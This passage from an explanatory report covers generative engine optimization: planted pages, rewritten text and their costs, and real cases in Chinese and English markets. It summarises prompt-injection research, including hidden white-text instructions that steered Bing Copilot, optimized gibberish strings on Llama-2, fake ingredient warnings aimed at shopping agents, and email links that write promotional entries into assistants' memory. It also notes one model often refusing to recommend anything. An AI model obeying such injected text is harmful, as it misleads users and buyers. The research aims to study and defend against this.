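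There is fairly good evidence that narrow questions about well-known subjects are vulnerable. Germain's hot-dog page made claims about real journalists, and the breaking-news pages in Guerra and colleagues' test made claims about real events. One page presented green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi as coordinated political branding, and it appeared in all nine answers. Another claimed that an invented hair tool shown at the CES technology fair could cure headaches, and it appeared in eight. Extensive coverage of the event did not keep these pages out of the answers when none of that coverage addressed the question.

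Heavy coverage may protect some topics from this kind of influence. As an informal check, the researchers tested a page with a nonsensical claim linking an acrylic-nail company to the Epstein files, which had received enormous attention. The page appeared in only one of nine answers, but one page is too little evidence to explain why.

These results concern new claims about well-known subjects. They do not show that a planted page could override what many sources have already reported, such as which company owns the hotel chain. The weak results for the debate about programmers suggest that this would be much harder.

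There is least evidence about obscure people and organisations. The closest test used five little-visited travel destinations. Liu and colleagues got a planted article into AI answers about each one, so planted articles can appear even when a topic already has some coverage. They did not report how often the articles appeared.

A business also differs from a remote destination in that it usually has its own website, which a search for its name is likely to find, and can publish a reply. The five planted pages, which make up 63% of the evidence by simple count, might therefore have less than 63% of the influence. But the roofer's website probably describes its services and prices without mentioning that the firm has never lost its licence. If a rival's planted page claims that the firm has lost it, that page may be the only one that addresses the question.

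Nobody has measured how these two effects balance out. Both research groups avoided false claims that could damage real people or organisations. Such claims are the most worrying case and the hardest to test ethically.

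## How wording and hidden instructions change recommendations

A planted page has few competitors in a data void, but it may have many when someone asks an AI search system for the best camera or the best roofer in a large city. The page's author can try to improve its chances of being recommended by rewriting the visible text or adding instructions meant for the AI system. In laboratory tests, both methods have changed what models recommend. Evidence from live services is more limited, and it suggests that a page's wording matters less than whether the system retrieves the page at all.

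### The nine edits that started GEO

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term generative engine optimization in *GEO*. They built a simple AI search system in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 used the top five Google results for a question to write an answer with citations. For each question, they chose one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. Some edits changed only the style, while others added material such as quotations or statistics.

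The researchers then measured how much of the answer cited the edited page. They counted the words in each sentence that cited it and gave later sentences less weight, on the assumption that fewer people read them:

weighted share = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / total words in answer

The sum covers only the sentences that cite the page. In a ten-sentence answer, the last sentence counts about 40% as much as the first. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the five pages' shares added up to 100%. A page with no advantage would get about 20%.

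| Edit | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% |
| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41% and is the main source of the claim that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that people often repeat this figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. But the experiment did not measure clicks. It also did not measure the chance that a search would find the page, because the page was always one of the five. Adding quotations also raised the average share from 24.1% to 29.1%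 in a test on Perplexity, a live AI search service. However, the researchers uploaded the texts as files, so the test did not involve Perplexity's own search.

The pages' shares had to add up to 100%, so one page could gain only if others lost. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top page lost 30.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this as a way for small websites to compete with large companies, but it could also help someone with a misleading page. Martinez points out that the method did not strictly require the added statistics and references to be true, so a made-up figure might work as well as a real one.

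### Newer tests of the same advice

Later research has been less encouraging about general writing tips, though rewriting can still work. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested rewriting methods on several tasks and subjects, including cases where competing pages used them too, and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the list of sources given to the model worked much better. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes software that identifies an AI system's preferences and rewrites pages to suit them, which outperformed earlier GEO methods on three datasets.

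*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) instead let live services choose their own sources. They collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days to questions about American home internet providers and small business-software companies.

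Marketers often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions or a summary box to a page. In the home internet data, neither feature made a significant difference to citations among pages on the same website. Across websites, pages with a question block received 18.1% more citations than pages without one, and pages with a summary box received 20.9% more. This is because popular websites use these features more, and AI systems cite those websites more for other reasons.

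The feature that did hold up was how closely a page matched the questions people asked. Among pages on the same website, those whose best paragraph matched a question one standard deviation more closely received 15.5% more citations. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website, while the results of ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that either the page features or the search results caused the citations.

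It fits what Guerra and colleagues found in data voids, where page features made no detectable difference. On ordinary pages, they found that the odds of ChatGPT citing a page were 42% lower when its prose was fluent, although making prose more fluent had been one of the more successful edits in 2023.

Well-known companies have an advantage that their competitors cannot remove by editing a page. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of internet brands had no supporting page, so the names probably came from the model's training. In controlled tests, changing the brand names changed the rankings of products with identical facts. The models had much less information about the small software companies in the study, which held a stable position in the answers only when a search found evidence about them. The same is probably true of a local roofer.

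### Text that pushes a product up the list

Some researchers have tested text designed only to manipulate a model. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Meta's open model Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended one of the machines, which was priced at $199. The researchers added a string of text to that machine's description, and a program repeatedly replaced parts of the string to make the model more likely to list the machine first. After 100 rounds of changes, it was the model's top recommendation.

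The finished string looks like gibberish to a human reader. When the researchers shuffled the list of products, the string improved the machine's ranking in only about 40% of trials and made almost no difference in the rest. Optimizing the string on shuffled lists made it more reliable. The method requires access to the model's weights, which anyone can download for Llama-2 but not for ChatGPT. Similar strings have sometimes worked on closed models in other research, but Kumar and Lakkaraju did not test whether theirs would.

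Prompt injection needs no such access. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) reports an experiment using web pages for invented products, some with instructions hidden in tiny white text. When asked to choose between two comparable invented cameras, Microsoft's Bing Copilot always recommended both if neither page contained hidden instructions. When one page did, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, mainly because it recommended the other less often than before.

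Hidden instructions also helped an invented camera compete with real ones from famous brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. They raised the rate at which Copilot recommended it from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. In some cases, addressing the AI system by name and praising the product was enough, without any instruction on the page.

Sellers who all add hidden instructions can end up worse off, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Nestaas and colleagues tested four competing products and found that a seller always gained by adding the instructions, whatever the others did. But as more sellers added them, the systems recommended all of the products less often. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

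The researchers' pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so most of the tests told the AI system to search the researchers' own website. The exception was a question about their laboratory, which they tested with ordinary searches. They claimed in a footnote on the laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that this page was the only reliable source about the laboratory's work. The footnote influenced both Copilot and Perplexity, which often failed to cite the laboratory's main website even though it was the top search result. A research laboratory is a narrow topic, so this small test is probably closer to the roofer's situation than the camera tests are. But the GitHub page already ranked highly, and a rival would first have to get a page into the same position.

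### A warning about an ingredient that does not exist

A seller can also influence a recommendation without hidden text or a false statement in the product listing. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* on AI agents, models that can search and make choices for a user. The seller invents a substance and truthfully states in the listing that the product is free of it. A planted page elsewhere on the web claims that the substance is dangerous. An agent that looks up the substance may then prefer the one product advertised as free of it.

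The researchers used real listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs and holiday rentals. They gave each model seven listings to rank, added the statement to one, and counted how often that listing finished in the top two. The main tests used eight closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3. On average, the models placed the listing in the top two this often:

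| Listings | Statement only | Statement and warning in a search result | Statement and warning at the start of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The last column is an upper limit, because an outsider normally cannot write in the user's message. The search result is the realistic case, and it raised the listing's chance of reaching the top two by 5 to 17 percentage points over the statement alone. The smallest increase, for rentals, could be due to chance.

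These averages combine very different results from different models. The search result helped the listing in most categories with the two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT 5.4 and the Grok models, it often made no difference or hurt the listing. GPT 5.4 mostly left the statement out of its explanations, and in one answer called it "confusing rather than reassuring".

When the researchers asked directly, all but one model identified the warning as fake in at least 98% of trials. But when the models were ranking products, only 2.1% of the 1,600 explanations the researchers checked identified the warning as manipulation. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often, in 6–10% of its explanations depending on the category. In one case it called the warning fabricated and still promoted the product.

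The direct questions came in separate conversations, so the models may often have failed to recognize the fake when they made their choices. The results still show that being able to spot a fake is little protection if a model does not check for one while doing another task.

Telling models to distrust every unfamiliar substance would cause other problems, because new substances and laws appear all the time. The researchers asked the models to rate how real various concepts seemed. The models rated a real concept that had appeared after their training higher than an invented one only 56–71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

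Davidson and colleagues wrote the search results themselves rather than publishing warnings on the web. They tested separately whether the models would look up the substance, and the Claude models did so consistently. But for that test they had instructed the models to take any steps needed to be confident about the ingredients, so agents used by ordinary shoppers might search less often.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

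Microsoft (2026) provides the most direct evidence that companies use promotional prompt injection. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in emails over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts designed to save a promotional message in the assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance.

Many of these links were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contained both the request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved that instruction, it could affect later conversations about other subjects. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

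This method avoids competing for search rankings, but it can affect only people who click the link. A roofer who put such a button on the firm's website would mostly reach people who had already found the firm. Users can also check their assistant's saved memories and delete the entry.

Microsoft used an invented website to show that a link could add an entry to an assistant's memory. It did not report how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants saved the messages, or whether anyone later received a different recommendation. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions of dollars because of a biased answer is hypothetical. The report shows that companies tried to influence AI assistants, but it does not show an effect on users.

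### From the laboratory to a live search

Most of the large effects come from tests in which the researchers decided what the model would read:

| Source | How the text reached the model | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Researchers supplied five pages or uploaded files | GPT-3.5, Perplexity |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | Researchers supplied ten product descriptions | Llama-2 |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Live search, mostly limited to the researchers' website | Bing Copilot, Perplexity |
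| Davidson and colleagues | Researchers wrote the search result | Eight closed models in the search test |
| Chen and Koudas | Live search of the public web | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Microsoft | A user clicks a prepared link | Several AI assistants |

In an ordinary search, a page's overall chance is the product of two others:

chance of recommendation = chance of retrieval × chance of recommendation once retrieved

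The hidden instructions in the camera test raised the second of these chances from 34.0% to 59.4%. If a live search retrieved the page only 5% of the time, the overall chance would rise from 1.7% to 3.0%. In a crowded market, an author may gain more by getting the page retrieved more often. Martinez also warns that edits meant to attract citations can make a page harder to retrieve.

The laboratory tests may be more realistic for narrow topics. If a town has five roofers, an AI search system may well retrieve a page about each, much as GPT-3.5 received five pages in the original GEO experiment. Wording could then influence which firm the system recommends.

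It is also unclear how long these effects last. Microsoft reports that Copilot no longer responded to some of the memory prompts that had worked before. In 2024, Microsoft said it was adding protections against the attacks Nestaas and colleagues reported. Anthropic had released two newer Opus models by the time the study of AI agents came out. A page can also lose its place in the answers without a deliberate fix. Chen and Koudas compared how often the systems cited different pages on the same website in two-week periods. After ten weeks, the citation rates shared only 14% of their variation with the earlier rates for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity.

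Newer models are not necessarily harder to influence. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, each company's stronger model looked up the invented substance more often than its weaker one, so it would have had more chances to find the planted warning.

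## What influencing AI answers costs

Getting AI systems to repeat a claim about a subject nobody else has written about can cost less than $20 and take an hour or two. Changing how they describe a well-known company costs far more, and an actor with a small budget may not be able to do it at all. Text is cheap to produce in both cases, but changing the company's description takes more pages, and it is harder to publish them where AI systems will find them.

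### Where the money goes

The cost has five parts:

total cost = writing + placement + checking + upkeep + (chance of being caught × loss if caught)

AI has cut the cost of writing more than any other cost. Alber and colleagues generated their false medical articles with a language model for about a fifth of a cent each. Websites are also quick to make. In July 2026, the marketer Deana Burke invented a deodorant brand, paid $11.25 for a domain and built a three-page site in about an hour, according to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and other systems began recommending the deodorant within three weeks. Burke had also published one article about it, but no fake customer videos or Reddit spam.

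Publishing posts is harder than writing them, because a language model can write a hundred posts in minutes but cannot give a new account several years of history. Of the 22 publishing sites that Liu and colleagues tried, 19 had low or medium barriers to opening an account. Some then allowed only two posts a day, and one large Chinese news site required 1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article over the previous month. Guerra and colleagues' planted pages did best on an established domain, and they note that old, established domains are scarcer and more expensive than new ones.

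Checking whether the pages worked is cheap but slow. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half of the brands that AI systems suggested changed when the agency asked the same question twice, so a reliable check takes many repeated questions. By a standard statistical calculation, detecting a rise in a firm's mentions from 10% to 20% of answers takes about 200 answers from before the change and 200 from after it. Because ChatGPT limited their free accounts, Guerra and colleagues had to send their questions in batches of 40, an hour apart. They also waited 25 days after publication for the answers to become stable enough to measure.

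Upkeep includes renewing domains, replacing deleted posts and publishing new pages as AI systems cite the old ones less. AI makes rewriting a page cheaper, but the author still has to get the new version published.

The risk of being caught is the hardest cost to estimate, and nobody has measured how often it happens. Liu and colleagues point out that an AI answer shows a link to a page but not who paid for it, so a single page is rarely proof of manipulation. Investigators can look for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several sites and posts published within minutes of each other. Rewording every post with a language model hides the copying but not the timing or the account's history. The owner of a throwaway account loses almost nothing if a site deletes it, but a roofing firm caught spreading lies about a rival could lose customers or face a lawsuit. A Chinese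 broadcast exposé in March 2026 also brought the GEO trade unwanted publicity.

### What sellers charge

Liu and colleagues searched for companies selling influence over AI answers between January 2025 and March 2026. They found 13, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-language one. Only eight of the 13 advertised a price, and their entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Over a full year, six of those prices come to $3,000 or less, which a small-budget actor could afford, and the other two come to about $13,600 and $30,000.

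Nearly all the companies offered to write content, and most offered to monitor AI answers. Some of the Chinese companies advertised posting on other people's sites (the researchers give the number as three in their text and six in their table), but none of the five English-market companies did. The cheapest English-market subscription, at $29 a month, therefore pays mainly for measurement and advice, and the client still has to find somewhere to publish. The companies claimed between five and more than 800 clients each, but the researchers did not verify those numbers or test whether the services worked.

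The researchers made one purchase, to promote an imaging technique they had made up, with abbreviations and measurements that appeared nowhere else. They approached a seller as researchers who wanted more attention for a new publication. The seller offered a self-service plan for $70 and a managed one for $140 a year, but they chose the cheapest option, at $14. The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44, the seller had published 13 posts on five sites, and by 19:44 the Chinese assistant Doubao was citing one of them and repeating the invented details.

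The posts cost about $1.08 each, including the writing. The accounts that published them had previously written about unrelated businesses, so the buyer was in effect renting established accounts. AI did not make those accounts cheaper to build, but the seller can spread their cost over many clients, which lets a customer with $14 use them without building one.

This was a single purchase from one seller, and it produced a confirmed citation on one AI system. The subject was invented, so no other pages competed with the posts. The purchase shows that such a service can work quickly, but not how often it works or whether it would work for a real firm.

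Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their study of 56 data voids, or about $19 per topic. For 33 of the topics, at least one AI answer used or listed the planted page, so each successful topic cost about $33. The total covers the tests as well as the pages, so planting alone cost less, but it probably leaves out the researchers' time.

### Three budgets

These figures make it possible to sketch what a year of influence might cost for three kinds of subject. The sketch relies on several assumptions:

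- Work costs $25 an hour. Writing a page with AI takes half an hour, and finding a site and publishing the page there takes an hour.
- The planted pages have to make up a chosen share of all the relevant pages on the subject, with every page counting equally.
- For the two real subjects, half of the planted pages need replacing five times a year. This roughly matches the rate at which Zhen and colleagues estimated that citations fade.

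The budget for the empty topic is based on Burke's deodorant example and covers a three-page site, one article, three short updates and one month of monitoring at $29. The small firm's budget includes a year of monitoring at $29 a month, and the national brand's includes a year at $2,500 a month.

| | Empty topic | Small real firm | National brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing relevant pages | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
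| Planted share of the evidence | All | Half | A fifth |
| Pages planted at the start | 4 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Writing | $38 | $125 | $31,250 |
| Placement | $11 | $250 | $62,500 |
| Checking | $29 | $348 | $30,000 |
| Upkeep | $38 | $938 | $234,375 |
| Total for a year | About $115 | About $1,660 | About $358,000 |

Only the domain price and the hour spent building the site come from a test. The monitoring prices are as advertised, and the other figures are estimates. The table leaves out the risk of being caught.

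The totals depend heavily on the cost of publishing a page. At the $1.08 per post that Liu and colleagues paid, the small firm's total falls to less than $400 and the national brand's to about $39,000, most of which is for monitoring. But thousands of cheap posts about a famous company would probably rank below news articles and the company's own pages, so AI systems might never read them. The posts also wouldn't quickly change what the models had learned about the brand in training.

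The small firm's budget is the most worrying, because it is affordable and the subject is real. It is also the least certain, because nobody has tested whether supplying half of the pages about a small firm changes how AI systems describe it, and upkeep could cost much less if nobody else publishes anything newer.

Influencing a model through its training data looks expensive by comparison. At $1.08 each, the roughly 6,300 comments needed to place 250 documents would cost about $6,800, and the 260,000 needed for the smallest tested shift in preference would cost about $280,000. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* assumes automated commenting, which could make each comment far cheaper. But it also reports that post-training removed most of the shift.

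### Older ways to buy influence

Businesses could already pay for search engine optimization, press releases, reviews and advertising. In the United States, a local firm might pay several hundred dollars a month for search optimization and a similar amount to distribute one press release widely. A fake review might cost $5 to $20, and a click on an ad for an expensive service such as roofing might cost $10 or more. All of these figures are rough estimates.

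Search optimization, the practice most similar to GEO, still matters. *C-SEO Bench* found that a page's rank among the sources had more effect than its wording. A roofer who already pays to rank well in ordinary search therefore gets some influence over AI answers at no extra cost.

Press releases and advertisements carry the firm's own name, so they are poor tools for spreading a lie about a rival. They also go through checks that AI answers may lack. According to Dataiads, which advises online sellers, Google Shopping requires a real product with an identifier, stock and a seller, but an AI assistant can recommend a product that exists only on a web page.

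Paid reviews are a better comparison, because they also pass off advertising as independent opinion. According to a programme on the public television station TPT, the World Economic Forum estimates that about 4% of online reviews are fake and that they influence more than $150 billion of spending a year. It usually takes many fake reviews to move an average rating, whereas a single page may be enough to change an AI answer in a data void.

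GEO may not be cheap per person reached when few people ask about the subject. Suppose 50 people a month ask AI systems about a roofing firm, and planted pages influence a fifth of the answers. That makes 120 influenced answers a year, at about $14 each on the budget above, or about $3 each at the lower posting price. A local advertisement could cost about the same per customer, but planted pages have the advantage of looking like independent evidence.

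AI has clearly made writing cheaper, but for obscure subjects it has probably done more to increase the return on publishing. A domain and a three-page site were already cheap before ChatGPT, but hardly anyone would have visited a site for an unknown deodorant. Now an AI system can find the site and recommend the product to people who never see the page. CUHK Business School quotes the marketing professor Liao Chenxi on a similar tactic, in which a brand secretly publishes a top-ten list that favours its own products so that AI systems will recommend them.

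Evidence for a higher return is still limited because the tests count mentions and citations, not how many people bought something, avoided a firm or changed a vote because of a planted page.

### When competitors hold back

A roofer's return also depends on whether competitors do the same thing. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models the problem as a repeated game between two firms selling the same product. In each period, both firms decide whether to hold back or attack, which means trying to manipulate the AI system's ranking. Each then sees what the other did. The game has four variables:

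- *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds.
- *c* is the cost of an attack, as a fraction of all the profit available in the period.
- β is the fraction of the market's value that remains if both attacks succeed, since conflicting manipulation makes the answers worse and drives users away.
- δ is how much a firm values profit in the next period compared with profit now. At 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today.

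A firm that attacks alone takes the whole market if it succeeds and keeps half if it fails. The average payoffs are:

| What the firms do | Payoff to the first firm |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1/2 |
| Only the first attacks | 1/2 + *p*/2 − *c* |
| Only the second attacks | 1/2 − *p*/2 |
| Both attack | 1/2 − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c* |

If attacks are cheap enough, these payoffs create the same prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues saw among competing products.

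Repetition can prevent it, because a firm that attacks today risks retaliation tomorrow. Suppose that after one attack, both firms attack forever. Holding back then pays only if the firms are patient enough:

δ ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − β)*p*²)

The top of the fraction reflects the immediate gain from attacking, and the bottom adds the later losses from a ruined market. Hu also considers a milder response, in which the other firm retaliates once and then both stop attacking. The condition then becomes δ ≥ 1 − 2*c*/*p*.

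Take two roofers in a market with $10,000 of profit per period, and let β be 0.6, so that two successful attacks destroy 40% of the market's value. These are invented figures, but they show how the condition works:

| Chance of success | Cost of an attack | Minimum δ, permanent retaliation | Minimum δ, retaliation once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 50% | $100 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
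| 30% | $100 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 10% | $100 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Cutting the price from $1,000 to $100 makes restraint much harder to sustain. If the firms retaliate only once, restraint lasts only if they value the next period's profit almost as much as today's.

The third row shows how a partial defence can backfire. When an AI company reduces the success rate of attacks from 50% to 30%, the minimum δ under permanent retaliation rises from 0.80 to 0.83. Attacks bring in less, but the chance that both firms' attacks succeed and damage the market falls even faster, from 25% to 9%, so retaliation deters less. This effect disappears if the firms retaliate only once, because they then never attack at the same time.

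Some defences may not change what attackers do. If a roofer with a δ of 0.8 could choose the strength of a $100 attack, the most profitable success rate would be about 31%, because stronger attacks would do more damage to the market later. A defence that caps success at 40% would not change that choice. The cap would have to be 12.5% or lower to make restraint worthwhile. Hu calls the range in which a cap has no effect a "futile defense region".

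If the $1,000 in the first row were a one-time expense, such as buying software, the minimum δ would be 0.75 instead of 0.50, because a firm that has already paid has less reason to stop. Measures that make every new attack expensive, such as repeated audits, therefore deter firms more than a single obstacle at the start.

Hu uses attack budgets of $15, $50 and $450 from earlier experiments to show that whether an attack is expensive depends on the profit at stake. A $450 attack costs 45% of the total profit per period in a market where that profit is $1,000, but less than 0.5% where it is $100,000. Small markets may be somewhat protected because attackers have little to gain, but that protection is weak when an attack costs $14.

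Real businesses probably hold back from attacking less often than the game predicts. In the game, permanent retaliation should nearly always deter firms that value next month's profit at well over 83 cents on the dollar, as most firms that expect to stay open would. But real firms can retaliate only if they know who attacked, and posts can be anonymous. Hu acknowledges that assuming firms can identify attackers makes restraint as likely as possible. Some actors, such as a council candidate a week before an election, also have no future rounds in which rivals could retaliate. And when firms differ, whether they keep holding back depends on the one with the most to gain from attacking.

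Hu also concludes that once many firms are attacking, further attackers make restraint easier to sustain, because all the attackers have to share the gains. That part of the analysis is unreliable because its formula for a market in which everyone attacks counts some gains more than once. For the two roofers with a 50% chance of success, the formula gives each 70% of the market before costs.

### When everyone buys the same service

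*C-SEO Bench* found that the average gain from rewriting a page fell as more of its competitors used the same method. Martinez warns that a gain measured when only one person uses a method may drop to zero once the method becomes widespread.

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, measured this with 1,000 questions and five pages per question. They tracked one page's share of the answer while rewriting between none and all four of the other pages. They rewrote those pages using a mixture of methods, including added quotations and random combinations of edits. They measured the tracked page's share in much the same way as Aggarwal and colleagues.

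With no rivals optimizing, an unedited page received 20.0% of the answer, and adding statistics raised that to 23.1%. When all four rivals rewrote their pages, every single-edit method left the page below 20.0%. An unedited page's share also fell, averaging about 17.5% when at least one rival was optimizing. A firm may therefore pay for GEO just to limit its losses.

A more sophisticated service can keep its lead for longer. The researchers trained a language model to read the competing pages and choose a combination of edits. The edited page's share started at 32.6% and fell by only about a ninth as the rivals optimized. But none of the rivals used that method, and if all five pages did, the average share would return to 20%. The edits also moved the text much further from the original, with a faithfulness score of 4.9 against 8.3 for unedited pages. The score can't distinguish useful additions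 from invented ones, so a firm buying such edits would have to check them for false claims.

In these tests, the AI system always read the same five pages. When rivals compete by publishing more pages, the cost can keep rising. If a roofing firm has ten relevant pages and a competitor plants ten hostile ones, half the pages are hostile. If the firm responds with ten more, the hostile share falls to a third, and the competitor has to publish another ten to get back to half. The firm's response costs about as much as the attack, but the firm has to discover the attack first.

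## Who has tried it: companies, activists and political campaigns

Most of the known attempts to influence AI answers are self-promotion. Companies publish rankings that put themselves first, candidates rewrite their websites, and governments pay for sites that defend their policies. There are few documented cases of a small-budget actor planting a lie about somebody else, but such lies would also be the hardest to trace.

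### Peptide sellers on a health forum

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that some bodybuilders take. The moderators said companies selling these treatments had been using the forum to influence AI search, as Koebler reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026).

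Moderators see who posts and how often, so they are well placed to spot a marketing campaign. They had to infer the companies' aims, though, and they also blamed the forum's problems on a surge of interest in peptides and on members' heavy use of AI. Their account is good evidence of an attempt, but it does not show that a chatbot repeated the posts or that anyone bought a drug because of them.

The ban may also have a drawback. Someone who has a bad reaction to a peptide can no longer start a discussion about it there, which leaves AI systems with fewer independent accounts to use.

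### The trade that Chinese television exposed

On 15 March 2026, Chinese television exposed a trade in promotional articles, fake reviews and invented experts, all meant to make AI systems recommend clients' products. Some AI systems recommended the made-up smart wristband, for example, but nobody could buy it, so it was closer to a demonstration than a fraud. Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) lists other examples that could do more harm, including fake reviews that influenced people choosing a coffee machine and fictitious doctors from top hospitals who gave health advice.

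In another case, a little-known brand of Chinese liquor published articles on small websites claiming that it had the highest overall score of any brand, ahead of the famous Moutai and Wuliangye. Several AI systems then included it when asked for the ten best brands. This is surprising because so many pages already discuss Chinese liquor, though perhaps few of them ranked the brands. 北京青年报 does not report how many questions the systems were asked or how often the brand appeared, so the case shows only that such a claim can succeed on a widely covered topic.

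The trade continued after the broadcast, which 北京青年报 found had made more people aware of it. Some sellers that used to offer to influence AI answers now describe their service as improving how accurately AI systems understand a brand. Wang Dingtao told the newspaper that makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are especially keen, because their profit margins are high and their industries have few settled standards. Peptide sellers also have high margins and few settled standards.

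### Companies that rank themselves first

Other companies promote themselves openly on their own websites. Shopify, which runs online shops for businesses, has published at least 60 lists of the best e-commerce services and put itself first in every one, according to reporting by The Atlantic summarised in Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026). The design company Figma did the same in at least six lists. ClickUp, which makes project-management software, has published nearly 300.

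Il Post adds that lists of the best products account for 44% of the pages that AI systems cite. That figure comes from a narrower study, Allsopp's *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (2025). Allsopp, who works for the marketing software company Ahrefs, asked ChatGPT 750 questions seeking recommendations for software, products or agencies. Of the pages it cited, 43.8% were blog posts listing the "best" of something.

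Anyone, including independent reviewers, could have written those lists. A question about the best treadmill naturally leads to lists of the best treadmills, so the 44% figure does not measure manipulation. It also does not apply to other kinds of question.

Lists by the companies themselves are less common. Peec AI, a company that monitors AI search, analysed 232,000 citations across 13,000 "best of" lists about software between December 2025 and February 2026. The table combines its results with Allsopp's:

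| What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pages cited by ChatGPT that were "best" lists by any author | 43.8% | Allsopp |
| Software questions where ChatGPT cited a recommended company's own list | 34% | Allsopp |
| The same for agencies | 17.2% | Allsopp |
| The same for products | 4% | Allsopp |
| Citations of lists whose publishers ranked themselves first, on six AI systems | About 11% | Peec AI |
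| The same on ChatGPT alone | 3.6% | Peec AI |

The 34% and the 3.6% are compatible because the first is a share of questions and the second is a share of citations. An answer that cites a dozen sources counts towards the 34% even if only one of them is a self-written list.

Ahrefs later tested the tactic on its own products. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes 34 lists, reviews and opinion pieces that the company published on five websites. Some promoted its established software, and others promoted a new conference. The company collected 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot between February and May 2026.

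The pages helped the conference much more than they helped the software. After publication, the conference appeared in 72 combinations of question and assistant where it had been absent, and 82% of those new mentions came in answers that cited one of the company's pages. For the software, 6% of new mentions came in such answers, because other people's pages already recommended it.

The assistants named the conference in 66.4% of answers about the best conferences on search optimization, but in 15.8% of answers about the best marketing conferences. The same pages had more effect on the narrower question, where the conference was also a more plausible answer.

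But the tactic was unreliable. In 43% of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference, the assistant recommended competing events and did not name the conference. Between a page's first and last citation, the assistants cited it on only about one day in three. On one question, Copilot named the conference in 65% of its May answers, while ChatGPT never named it. The test had no comparison event, so it cannot show how many mentions the conference would have gained anyway. Makosiewicz does not report whether the mentions led to ticket sales.

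It would cost a roofer almost nothing to publish a list of the best roofers in town. If no independent list exists, the roofer's list might work more like the conference pages than the software pages.

### Few known attacks on competitors

There are few documented cases of a company using planted pages to damage a named competitor, though a company that ranks itself first does some harm to the rivals it places lower. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal public relations, told 北京青年报 that maliciously inventing negative claims about competitors can break the law, but the newspaper does not describe a case of a company doing so.

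Companies may have less to gain from such attacks. In a town with ten roofers, a customer who avoids one can go to any of the other nine, so a firm that pays for an attack on a rival gets only part of the business the rival loses. Praise for the firm itself brings customers directly and carries less legal risk.

Attacks may also go unnoticed. A targeted roofer would have to ask an AI system about their own firm, trace the answer to a page and then prove who wrote it. So the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

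### Protest against AI companies is a different aim

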